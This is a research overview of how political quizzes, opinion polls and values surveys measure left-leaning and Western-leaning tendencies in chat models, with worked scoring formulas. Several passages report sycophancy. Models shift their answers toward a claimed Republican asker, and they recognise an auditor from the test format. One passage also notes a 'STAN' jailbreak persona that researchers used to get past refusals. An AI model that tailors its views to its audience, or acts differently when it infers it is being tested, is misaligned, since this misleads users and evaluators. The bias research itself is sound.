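# Political and cultural leanings of language models that no developer says it chose

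## What a measured leaning is, and what it means for a system to embody a value

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since early 2023, researchers have given these models political quizzes, opinion polls and values surveys written for people. The models' answers usually resemble those of liberals or people in Western countries more than those of other groups. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a January 2023 preprint, by a team from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg, that found a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation" in ChatGPT. (A left-libertarian is left-wing on economics and permissive on social questions.) Many studies since have found something similar. Developers mostly say they did not aim for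 this leaning, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the tests.

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the whole quiz to six chat models. They scored agreement as +2 or +1 and disagreement as −1 or −2, depending on its strength, and flipped the sign for statements where agreement is the left-wing answer. For example, they class "The rich are too highly taxed" as right-wing, so a model that strongly disagrees with it gets −2. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about −1.1 over the quiz, slightly further left than if it had mildly taken the left-wing side of every scored statement.

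OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published six months before that test, opens by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Either OpenAI did not achieve this aim, or the test result of −1.1 means less than it seems to.

### How developers make a chat model

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text that includes parts of the internet. OpenAI gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". By learning to complete billions of sentences, the model picks up grammar, many facts, some reasoning ability and some of the biases in those sentences. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text.

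Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. Human reviewers rate possible answers to sample requests using the company's guidelines, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some developers use another model to do part of the rating from written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

Nobody in this sequence has to decide what the model should answer about taxes. The prediction stage rewards only correct guesses. The reviewers rate one answer at a time, and OpenAI told them in its guidelines not to favour any political group; the company called any biases that emerge anyway "bugs, not features". The model can still acquire a position in several ways. The training text may contain more of one view than of another. Reviewers have opinions, and OpenAI named their demographic make-up as a potential source of bias. And since no set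 of rated examples can cover every question, the model generalizes from the ratings to cases that no reviewer saw.

Some leanings are deliberate. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, and two of them were products with an overt political identity. Such leanings may be objectionable, but they are easier to explain than GPT-5's.

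### Four findings that share a name

A model has a leaning when its answers systematically tend towards the positions of one political or cultural group, whatever the cause. The term covers four different findings, which people often confuse in public debate.

The simplest kind of leaning is a stance, where an answer takes a side. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 disputed questions, including who owns Crimea and whether China is justified in governing Tibet. One of the nine then read all the answers and recorded which side each favoured, and nearly all favoured one. However, some prompts ended with the names of the two sides in brackets, which may have encouraged the models to pick one.

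An answer that avoids taking sides can also slant through what it puts first, what it omits and which words it uses. To measure slant, researchers need something to compare the answer with. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses two reference texts, one slanted left and one slanted right, and a grader places the answer between them on a five-point scale, so "balanced" means the midpoint between those two particular texts. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets, then checked whether the summaries read more like left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same events.

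A model's answers can be statistically closer to one group's poll answers than to another's without the model taking any stance. Törnberg and Schimmel took 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel, a standing survey panel run by the Pew Research Center, and compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and of Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how large a share of one set of answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the other set. As an invented example, suppose 50% of Democrats want more regulation of some industry, 40% want the same amount and 10% want less, while the figures for Republicans are 20%, 30% and 50%. A model that always answers "the same amount" is 0.6 steps from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so it is counted as closer to the Democrats.

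Departure from neutrality, lastly, makes sense only once someone has stated what neutral is. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares an AI-written encyclopedia with the human-written one, used language models as graders and gave them a definition inspired by Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule. When the researchers dropped the definition for a sample of 100 article pairs, the verdicts hardly changed. This is reassuring about the wording of the prompt. It is less so about the standard, since the graders may well have learned what neutrality is from Wikipedia. OpenAI uses a broader standard. As the technology news site The Decoder summarises it, the company counts five faults:

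- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an ambiguous topic
- refusing political questions without good reason

A model that refused every political question would fail badly on this standard without leaning left or right.

Two studies of the US midterm elections of November 2026 show how widely these findings can differ. In October the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and instructed it to name one candidate, a format called forced choice. The model picked the Democrat 97% of the time, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the result did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A week later, 160 Americans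 put election questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts for a Princeton audit. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The partisan differences the audit did find seemed to lie in emphasis. People can cite the first figure to call OpenAI's models partisan or the second to call them neutral, but the first measures which party's candidate a model picks when it must name one, and the second measures how often ChatGPT makes an outright recommendation when users ask for voting advice.

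### Left of what?

These findings all depend on where the political centre is, which differs between countries. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Gothenburg had six models write some 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the positions in them with those of the Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and that all except Grok mostly ended up around the middle of Swedish politics. Yet on American polls, models from several of the same families give answers closer to those of Democrats. The tasks may explain part of that gap, since the Swedish team had the models write analyses and opinion pieces, while the polls are multiple-choice. But a position to the left of the midpoint between the two main American parties can easily be in the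 centre of a European parliament.

What counts as the political middle also changes over time. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note that the Political Compass has been online since 2001 and that, to their knowledge, nobody has substantially revised its statements or weights. Its zero point isn't tied to the average opinion of any actual public either. One of its statements is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence, and Törnberg and Schimmel score agreement as left-wing. In a place that has since legalised the drug, agreeing means supporting current law. Törnberg and Schimmel also compare model answers from April 2026 with Pew answers from 2017 to 2021, so "closer to Democrats" means closer to the Democrats of those earlier years.

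### Intended, embodied and realized values

Even a well-chosen midpoint would leave open whether a measured leaning is a fact about the designers' intentions, the model itself, or its use. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel distinguishes intended values, which designers aim to build into a thing, from realized values, which its actual use brings about. Between the two he places embodied values, which belong to the thing itself.

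Van de Poel's example is a sea dike, which embodies safety because engineers design it to protect land from flooding and it does so when properly used. The intended, embodied and realized values can differ. If the engineers get the height wrong, they intended safety but the dike doesn't embody it. If a town behind a sound dike floods because someone left a gate open, the dike still embodies safety, but that safety isn't realized. Van de Poel holds that a thing embodies a value only if its designers intended that value, a condition other philosophers reject.

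These distinctions are harder to apply to learning systems than to dikes. In a later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than traditional technology because they learn and evolve. For GPT-5, OpenAI's intended value is even-handedness. The realized values depend on what people ask ChatGPT and what they do with the replies, and very few people give it a test of 62 statements with four options each. So the score of −1.1 measures neither the intended value nor the realized ones. If it is evidence about values at all, it must be evidence of something in the system itself.

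### A property of the system or of the test

When tests keep finding a leaning that nobody intended, it may be a lasting disposition of the system, which would show up under many conditions. It may instead be a measurement artifact, produced by the wording, format or setting of the test.

A test's format can by itself produce a large apparent leaning. Debevc and colleagues worked out the Political Compass's scoring formula and calculated the score of a model that always picks the first option on the list. In the usual order that option is "strongly disagree", and the model lands 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. To correct for this, they reverse the order of the options, the order of the letters or numbers that label them, or both, and average over all the versions, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out to zero. They describe whatever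 remains as "at least a content-linked statistical tendency", though not necessarily a political belief. With this correction, and with 300 sampled combinations of language, phrasing and answer format for each model setting, most of the eight open models they tested still leaned left and libertarian on average.

The same correction makes a score of zero ambiguous, because a model can score zero by holding moderate views or by answering at random. The smallest of the eight models scored close to the centre because its answers looked random, not because its outlook was moderate. Only half of them pointed in the left-libertarian direction, compared with about 70% for the largest model of the same family.

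A measured leaning should therefore be stable across wordings, formats and askers. Alali and colleagues tried five ways of prompting, including counter-arguments, reversed questions and translation, and found that the stance held in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. They build on the idea that a model may have a real leaning if its answer survives paraphrase, but may have a poor grasp of the question if its answer changes with the phrasing. That seems right, though on some questions a stable answer shows a widely shared view more than a political side. All nine models, for example, answered that women should have the same rights as men.

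Changing the asker's stated identity shifts the measured leaning more. In Törnberg and Schimmel's default test, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of 500 strongly partisan questions. When the prompt began with a line in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. A tendency to adapt answers to what the model infers the user wants to hear, known as sycophancy, is a real property of the model rather than a mere artifact of the test, but it is not a fixed position on the left–right scale.

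Agreement between instruments, meaning question sets with different scoring rules, is further evidence that a leaning is a property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel used three instruments, and all six models leaned left on each. But all three were multiple-choice, so the format could have produced the same artifacts in each. When the researchers had the models describe who was probably asking, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or the like, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Agreement between different methods is therefore stronger evidence. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that found left-leaning results in voting-advice statements, ratings of news sources and summaries of polarising news. The methods don't always agree, though. In the experiment with 1,018 news reports, Gemini's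 summaries leaned slightly to the right of GPT's, whereas on the Political Compass a Gemini model tied for the furthest left of Törnberg and Schimmel's six.

A disposition worth worrying about should also appear in ordinary use. A model's description of itself doesn't help establish this. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, answers that it holds no political views. The Princeton audit comes closer to ordinary use because people used their own accounts. In its preliminary figures, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, when it could draw on its memory of earlier conversations. This was true for Democrats and Republicans alike. Because the audit compared answers with memory on and off, it measured what personalisation adds but not where the answers stood to begin with.

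The most convincing evidence would be a cause in training, found by changing one ingredient while holding the rest constant and seeing the leaning move. Much of the literature offers far weaker evidence. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it examined fell on the economic left and the libertarian side of the Political Compass. It called the training data the likely reason, partly because the models differed so little from one another. But the models would also score alike if the quiz pushed them all the same way. Alali and colleagues found a more suggestive pattern. On all five of their questions about China, the Chinese model DeepSeek gave answers that matched the Chinese government's position, while the other models mostly gave the opposite answers. This suggests that a model's origin matters. The pattern cannot show whether the text, the ratings or an explicit instruction was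 responsible, and if it was an instruction, then somebody chose the leaning.

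## Political questionnaires and opinion polls given to chat models

Researchers put ready-made questions to chat models in two main ways. They can give a model a political quiz, whose scoring rules turn its answers into a position on a scale or a match with a party, or they can ask it questions from opinion polls and compare its answers with those of the people polled. Both methods normally use forced choice, and both have mostly found chat models to be left of centre. A quiz defines "left" by its author's decisions about which answers count as left-wing and where zero lies, while a poll comparison defines it by how Democrats and Republicans actually answered.

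### Quizzes that place a model on a scale

The earliest studies were small. A January 2023 preprint from Munich and Hamburg, with Jochen Hartmann as first author, found ChatGPT left-libertarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Hartmann's team typed the statements of the Political Compass into ChatGPT by hand, told it to answer only with one of the four options, and got a position of about (−7, −5). The first number is the economic score, and negative numbers mean left and libertarian. The team repeated the original prompt once and also tried a reversed order, a change of formality, negated statements and a Spanish translation, once each. A month later David Rozado published a study that used the same quiz without such checks and placed the same generation of model at about (−5, −5).

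Chat models' output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. With so little repetition, nobody could tell whether the two-point gap on the economic axis came from chance, the prompts or changes to the product.

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) put the same questions to ChatGPT 100 times, shuffling their order in every round. To turn the answers into a party leaning, they also had ChatGPT answer while impersonating supporters of each side, then checked which impersonation its ordinary answers resembled. They found a systematic bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation. The impersonation is a weaker part of the design because it compares ChatGPT's answers with its own portrayal of a Republican, not with the answers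 of real Republicans. If that portrayal is a caricature, ChatGPT's ordinary answers will look further from Republicans' views than they are.

The tests also covered only version 3.5 of ChatGPT in spring 2023, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a follow-up by the same three authors, found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American, but that the size and direction of the skew in the text and images it generated depended on the theme.

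After testing a single model, Rozado tested 20 chat models and 6 base models for *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025). He gave each model the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test ten times each. He sent every statement in a new conversation, between neutral phrases that prompted the model to choose an option, and he drew these phrases at random so that no single wording could tilt all the answers. Another model then matched each reply to one of the permitted options. On average over the three quizzes, the chat models scored left of centre on both the economic and the social axis, while the base models scored close to the centre.

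Rozado cautions that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, which can by itself produce a score near the centre. In his three other measures, which analyse free text, the base models leaned mildly left. So the quizzes alone can't show whether fine-tuning creates a leaning or makes an existing one easier to detect.

The Manhattan Institute, which published the 2025 report, is a conservative think tank in New York, and the report ends with policy recommendations, including procurement standards for AI systems and independent monitoring of their political bias. Readers might therefore want to see the result from someone with less of a stake in it. The other evidence here includes studies by university groups on several continents, which found leanings in the same direction. Rozado also acknowledges that his quizzes have limits, since most users never make a model pick from a fixed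 list and every political quiz has calibration biases of its own.

### Matching a model with political parties

Voting-advice tools avoid one of these problems because they compare answers with the positions of real parties. The best-known German one is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. People used it more than 26 million times before the 2025 federal election. It presents 38 statements, including one on whether a general speed limit should apply on all motorways. The user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral, and the tool calculates a percentage match with each party.

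Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 statements to ChatGPT (in an old version, GPT-3.5 Turbo), to the Chinese model DeepSeek and to xAI's Grok 3 mini, 100 times each. They then counted on how many statements the model's answer was identical to a party's. The results for the two models they ran in both German and English were:

| Party | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
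|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% |
| Die Linke (socialist) | 58% | 66% | 37% | 61% |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 34% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| AfD (right-wing populist) | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% |

Grok's English answers matched the Greens' positions on 66% of statements and the AfD's on 11%, although xAI's leaders had said they wanted to make Grok less "woke".

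The abstract calls the left-leaning result largely independent of language, which is true of the rough order of the parties but not of the percentages. Switching to German raised agreement with every party, including the AfD, which a move to the left could not do. The scoring is a likelier explanation. A neutral answer counts as a mismatch with every party that took a side, and the models answered "neutral" more often than the parties did. If the models gave fewer neutral answers in German, their agreement with every party would rise. Kurtulus and Kruspe report that an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study by Luca Rettenberger and colleagues, on the 2024 European election, found clearer stances in German than in English, which fits this explanation. The percentages therefore depend on how often a model takes a side as well as which side it takes.

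The order of the parties is more informative, though not very precise. In German, ChatGPT agreed with the Greens on 32 statements, the SPD on 29 and the AfD on 10. The three-statement gap between the Greens and the SPD is weak evidence that the model prefers one to the other, but the gap between either party and the AfD is much stronger evidence of a preference.

Rettenberger's group also found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports the same for another set of models on German political statements. Its score for left-leaning bias averaged 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 14% for models with 32 billion and 22% for larger ones. Size may not be the direct cause. Small models answer more erratically, so part of the trend could arise because larger models express the same tendency more consistently.

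### Comparing a model with poll respondents

Party programmes are a poor guide to the views of ordinary voters, who often disagree with the party they vote for. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with survey respondents instead. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to privacy, and calculated how each of 60 demographic groups answered. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

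A group of people gives a spread of answers, so the comparison needs a spread from the model too. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for its next word before producing one, so the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters that stood for the answer options rather than asking each question repeatedly. They set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

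The similarity between a model and a group on one question is then

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, the measure that Törnberg and Schimmel later used on a similar set of Pew questions. When the options stand in order, one step apart, W is easy to calculate. For each option, add up the share of answers that fall on it or on an earlier one. This gives a cumulative distribution for the model and another for the group. W is the sum of the gaps between them. It can't exceed N − 1, the value when one side always picks the first option and the other always picks the last, so the similarity runs from 0 to 1.

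Suppose a question offers four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with these invented answers:

| | Answers to options 1 to 4 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | 60%, 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Democrats | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 50%, 80%, 95%, 100% |
| Republicans | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 10%, 30%, 60%, 100% |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so W is 0.25. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.083, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.92. For the Republicans, the gaps are 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0, so W is 1.5 and the similarity is 0.5. The researchers average the similarities over all questions to get an overall score.

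The formula gives a model a higher score for reproducing the disagreement inside a group, which can make the scores hard to interpret. A model that always chooses option 1, the Democrats' favourite, has a similarity to the Democrats of only 0.75. A model with no view at all, which spreads its answers evenly over the four options, gets the same score. Their similarities to the Republicans are 0.33 and 0.83 respectively. Judging a model's leaning therefore requires comparing its scores across groups, because a single score indicates little.

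### What Santurkar and colleagues found

None of the nine models resembled the American public very closely. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models were most similar to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's fine-tuned models were instead most similar to people who were liberal, well-off, well-educated and not religious. The scores for two of OpenAI's models show what this shift consisted of:

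| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The fine-tuned model is less similar to every group, including liberals. It counts as more liberal because its similarity is only 0.05 lower for liberals but 0.11 lower for the very conservative. Its similarity is lower partly because, on most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, much like the invented model that always chooses option 1. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, while actual Democrats' answers were far more varied. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with only the most common answer in each group, it matched liberals and moderates well. They describe the result as close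 to a caricature of those groups.

Fine-tuning did not always bring a liberal shift. The fine-tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed closest to moderates, much like the base models. On religion, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor gave answers closer to those of conservatives. The distinction between base and fine-tuned models was somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had to rely on the companies' incomplete public descriptions and suspected that one "base" model might have had some fine-tuning.

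All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The choice of people to rate answers during training may help explain this, since OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were 65 or older. But there was no public information about the raters for its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that raters caused the mismatch. Raters could not fully explain it, because the base models were trained without them and also matched these groups poorly.

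The researchers then tried to steer the models towards particular groups. They chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and used three methods to tell the model which group to represent: including an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, adding a short biographical statement, or instructing the model to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept the result of the method that worked best. Even with this generous scoring, the improvements were modest. Most models moved closer to all the groups by similar amounts, so the groups they had matched badly still lagged behind. These 2023 models were hard to steer in this way, whereas those that Törnberg and Schimmel tested in 2026 changed their answers markedly when the asker merely claimed to be a Republican.

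Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompt templates and a different order of answer options, and the main results held. This makes the study more reliable than the quizzes of the same year. However, it used only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers call it an open question whether the same leaning would appear in conversation. Santurkar had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, and was working at OpenAI by September 2023. There is little sign that either connection softened the paper, since its least flattering findings are about OpenAI's models.

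### Forty-three models and a question of cut-offs

All nine of those models came from only two companies and are now obsolete. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, released between April 2023 and September 2024. The researchers took their questions from Pew and from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Four topics were highly polarised: the presidential race, immigration, abortion, and which party would handle various problems better. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, varying the order of the answer options.

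Peng and colleagues did not compare the models with respondents. They classed each answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral and combined the counts in one score:

score = (D − R) / T × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

D and R are the numbers of pro-Democrat and pro-Republican answers, and T is the total. H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how mixed they are. It is 0 if all the answers fall in one class and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if they divide evenly among the three classes. The second factor therefore shrinks the score of an inconsistent model. A score of +1 means every answer was pro-Democrat, and −1 means every answer was pro-Republican.

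Forty-one models gave enough valid answers to be scored. Their scores averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 to 1.00. The researchers labelled models above 0.4 "left-leaning" (10 models), those from 0 to 0.4 "centre-left" (19) and those between −0.4 and 0 "centre-right" (12). The general direction agrees with the earlier studies, but more than a quarter of the models scored slightly on the Republican side, which hardly ever happens on the Political Compass.

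The labels need careful reading, because the researchers chose the cut-offs themselves and the formula makes "centre" a broad category. If a model gives eight pro-Democrat answers and two pro-Republican ones, the first factor is 0.6. The entropy is about 0.72, which makes the second factor about 0.54 and the score 0.33. A model that sides with the Democrats four times out of five is therefore labelled "centre-left". Surprisingly, "centre-right" was the most common label for American models, but in the regional comparison 7 were centre-right, 6 centre-left and 3 left-leaning, so a majority were still on the Democratic side.

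A model's country of origin had no statistically significant effect on its label, and models from the same developer did not always score similarly. Google's open Gemma 2 models had two of the three lowest scores, while its Gemini 1.5 Pro had the third-highest at 0.80. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM 2.5 20B both scored 1.00. These results are hard to explain by national culture or company politics alone.

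Missing answers are a bigger problem for this study than for Santurkar's. The models gave valid answers only 66% of the time on average, and closed models, which users can reach only through the company's own service, just 45% of the time. A closed model's score may therefore be based on an unrepresentative set of questions. When a model refused to answer, the researchers tried again with a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get round its safeguards, which told it to play STAN, a character who strives to avoid norms. It is reassuring that most models answered similarly under both prompts, but using a persona seems at odds with the study's aim of testing models without one.

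Peng and colleagues also found no consistent link between a model's size and its leaning, contrary to the German studies. They could check this only for open models, and they compared many unrelated families, whereas the German studies found the trend in a few families tested on German issues. Both results can be right if size matters within some families and differences between developers outweigh it elsewhere.

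### Twenty-six models on three inventories

Peng and colleagues still used one set of questions and one scoring rule. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8 Values quizzes to 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The Political Compass combines attitudes to state authority and cultural progressivism on its social axis, while SapplyValues scores them separately. 8 Values has four axes. Each model took each quiz ten times, and the researchers entered its answers on the official websites, so it received the same scores as a person giving those answers would.

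On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception, Command R from the Canadian company Cohere, scored left of centre economically but slightly authoritarian.

The scores were also very stable. Differences between models accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation on each axis, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the rest. Four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, each received the same economic score on the Political Compass in all ten runs. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the leaning is a persistent characteristic of the models. Repetition alone can't establish that, because all ten runs used the same prompt, which described the task as an academic test and required a bare code as the answer. Repetition rules out chance, but not the possibility that the prompt pushed the models in the same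 direction every time. Debevc and colleagues tested this better by varying their prompts.

The audit does change one part of the procedure, the quiz, and here the results diverge. These are average scores for five of the models:

| Model | Political Compass: economic (minus = left) | Political Compass: social (minus = libertarian) | SapplyValues: authority (plus = authoritarian) | 8 Values: liberty (above 50 = libertarian) |
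|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | +1.7 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | +1.3 | 72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.6 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 60 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 | 68 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 46 |

GPT-5 scored as strongly libertarian on the Political Compass, moderately libertarian on 8 Values and mildly authoritarian on SapplyValues. It was one of 21 models, out of 26, on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues. Across all the models, the Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority score (0.05) but a substantial one with cultural progressivism (−0.64). Models that gave more progressive answers tended to score as more libertarian on the Political Compass. The researchers infer that, for language models, the Political Compass social axis mainly measures cultural attitudes rather than views on the power of the state.

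Other parts of the result changed little from quiz to quiz. All 26 models were culturally progressive on both SapplyValues and 8 Values. All 26 were economically left of centre on the Political Compass. On each of the other two quizzes, 25 were left of centre and Grok 4 was slightly to the right. "Economically left and culturally progressive" is thus a fair summary of how these models answer quizzes. The label "libertarian", which has been applied to chat models since Hartmann's preprint, depends a good deal on one quiz.

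Sakhawat and colleagues also report that closed models were more progressive than open ones, averaging 4.5 and 2.6 on the SapplyValues scale. They give a probability of less than one in 10²⁵ that chance would produce such a gap. This figure treats every run as an independent observation, although ten near-identical runs of one model provide little more evidence than one. The gap may well be real, but the evidence comes from a couple of dozen models, many from the same few companies.

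Finally, the researchers checked whether quiz scores predict behaviour in a different task. They had the same models rate the political bias of about 1,000 news articles from far left to far right, and compared the ratings with those of Ground News, a service that combines ratings from several media monitors. On average, the models placed articles about a quarter of a step further left than Ground News did. But a model's economic score on the quizzes explained less than 1% of the variation in its errors on economic news, so the score would have been almost no help in choosing a model for this task. The test is rough because Ground News rates whole outlets, not single articles.

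## Cross-national surveys of cultural values

With American polls and German voting tools, researchers can compare a model with the voters of one country. Surveys that cover many countries can show whether a model answers more like a Swede, an American or a Jordanian on matters such as religion, family and trust. Most researchers who have made this comparison found that chat models answer like people in rich Western countries. Later tests support this general finding but give much less support to the exact positions that studies report for particular models.

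The main source is the World Values Survey, which academic teams have run since 1981. It now covers 120 countries and territories, and a new wave starts every few years. Interviewers ask representative samples the same questions, usually face to face. Researchers then give those questions to a model, usually as multiple choice.

### From ten answers to a point on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised a map that places each country by two scores based on its residents' survey answers. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

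A country's position depends on ten items. Eight are single questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two are short indices, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want to see in children.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map from the 88 countries with complete data. They averaged each country's answers and rescaled the items so that all ten had the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten items on which the countries differ most (PC1). It also finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences (PC2). Finally, they stretched the result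 to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The same formulas turn a model's ten answers into two coordinates, and its cultural distance from a country is the length of the straight line between their points. This reduction loses information. A model whose answers show less trust than the Finns' but more tolerance of homosexuality can still have the same coordinates as Finland, because both answers count towards the same axis.

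### Three studies from 2023

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. Unlike Santurkar's team, they used a measure that ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree strongly" as equally far from "agree" and "disagree strongly".

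The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But its answers could still differ considerably from those of even the most similar country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

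A few months later, a Harvard team tested OpenAI's GPT in *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The team sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and compared them, on 262 variables, with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The team also measured GPT's similarity to each country by correlating its answers with the country's average answers. Across the 49 countries with the necessary data, this similarity tended to be lower the farther a country was from the United States on an existing measure of cultural distance, with a correlation of −0.70.

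Atari's team describes this as a bias towards WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These features tend to go together, so the survey can't fully separate them. GPT's similarity to a country correlated even more strongly with the country's score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85) than with its cultural distance from the United States. So "like people in highly developed countries" may describe GPT at least as well as "like Americans". In some patterns in the data, GPT also differed from every country.

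The same team gave GPT a task with no political or moral content. Shown "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, whereas people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. Over 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Training a chat model to avoid offensive opinions probably doesn't explain this result, so the text GPT learned from is a more likely source.

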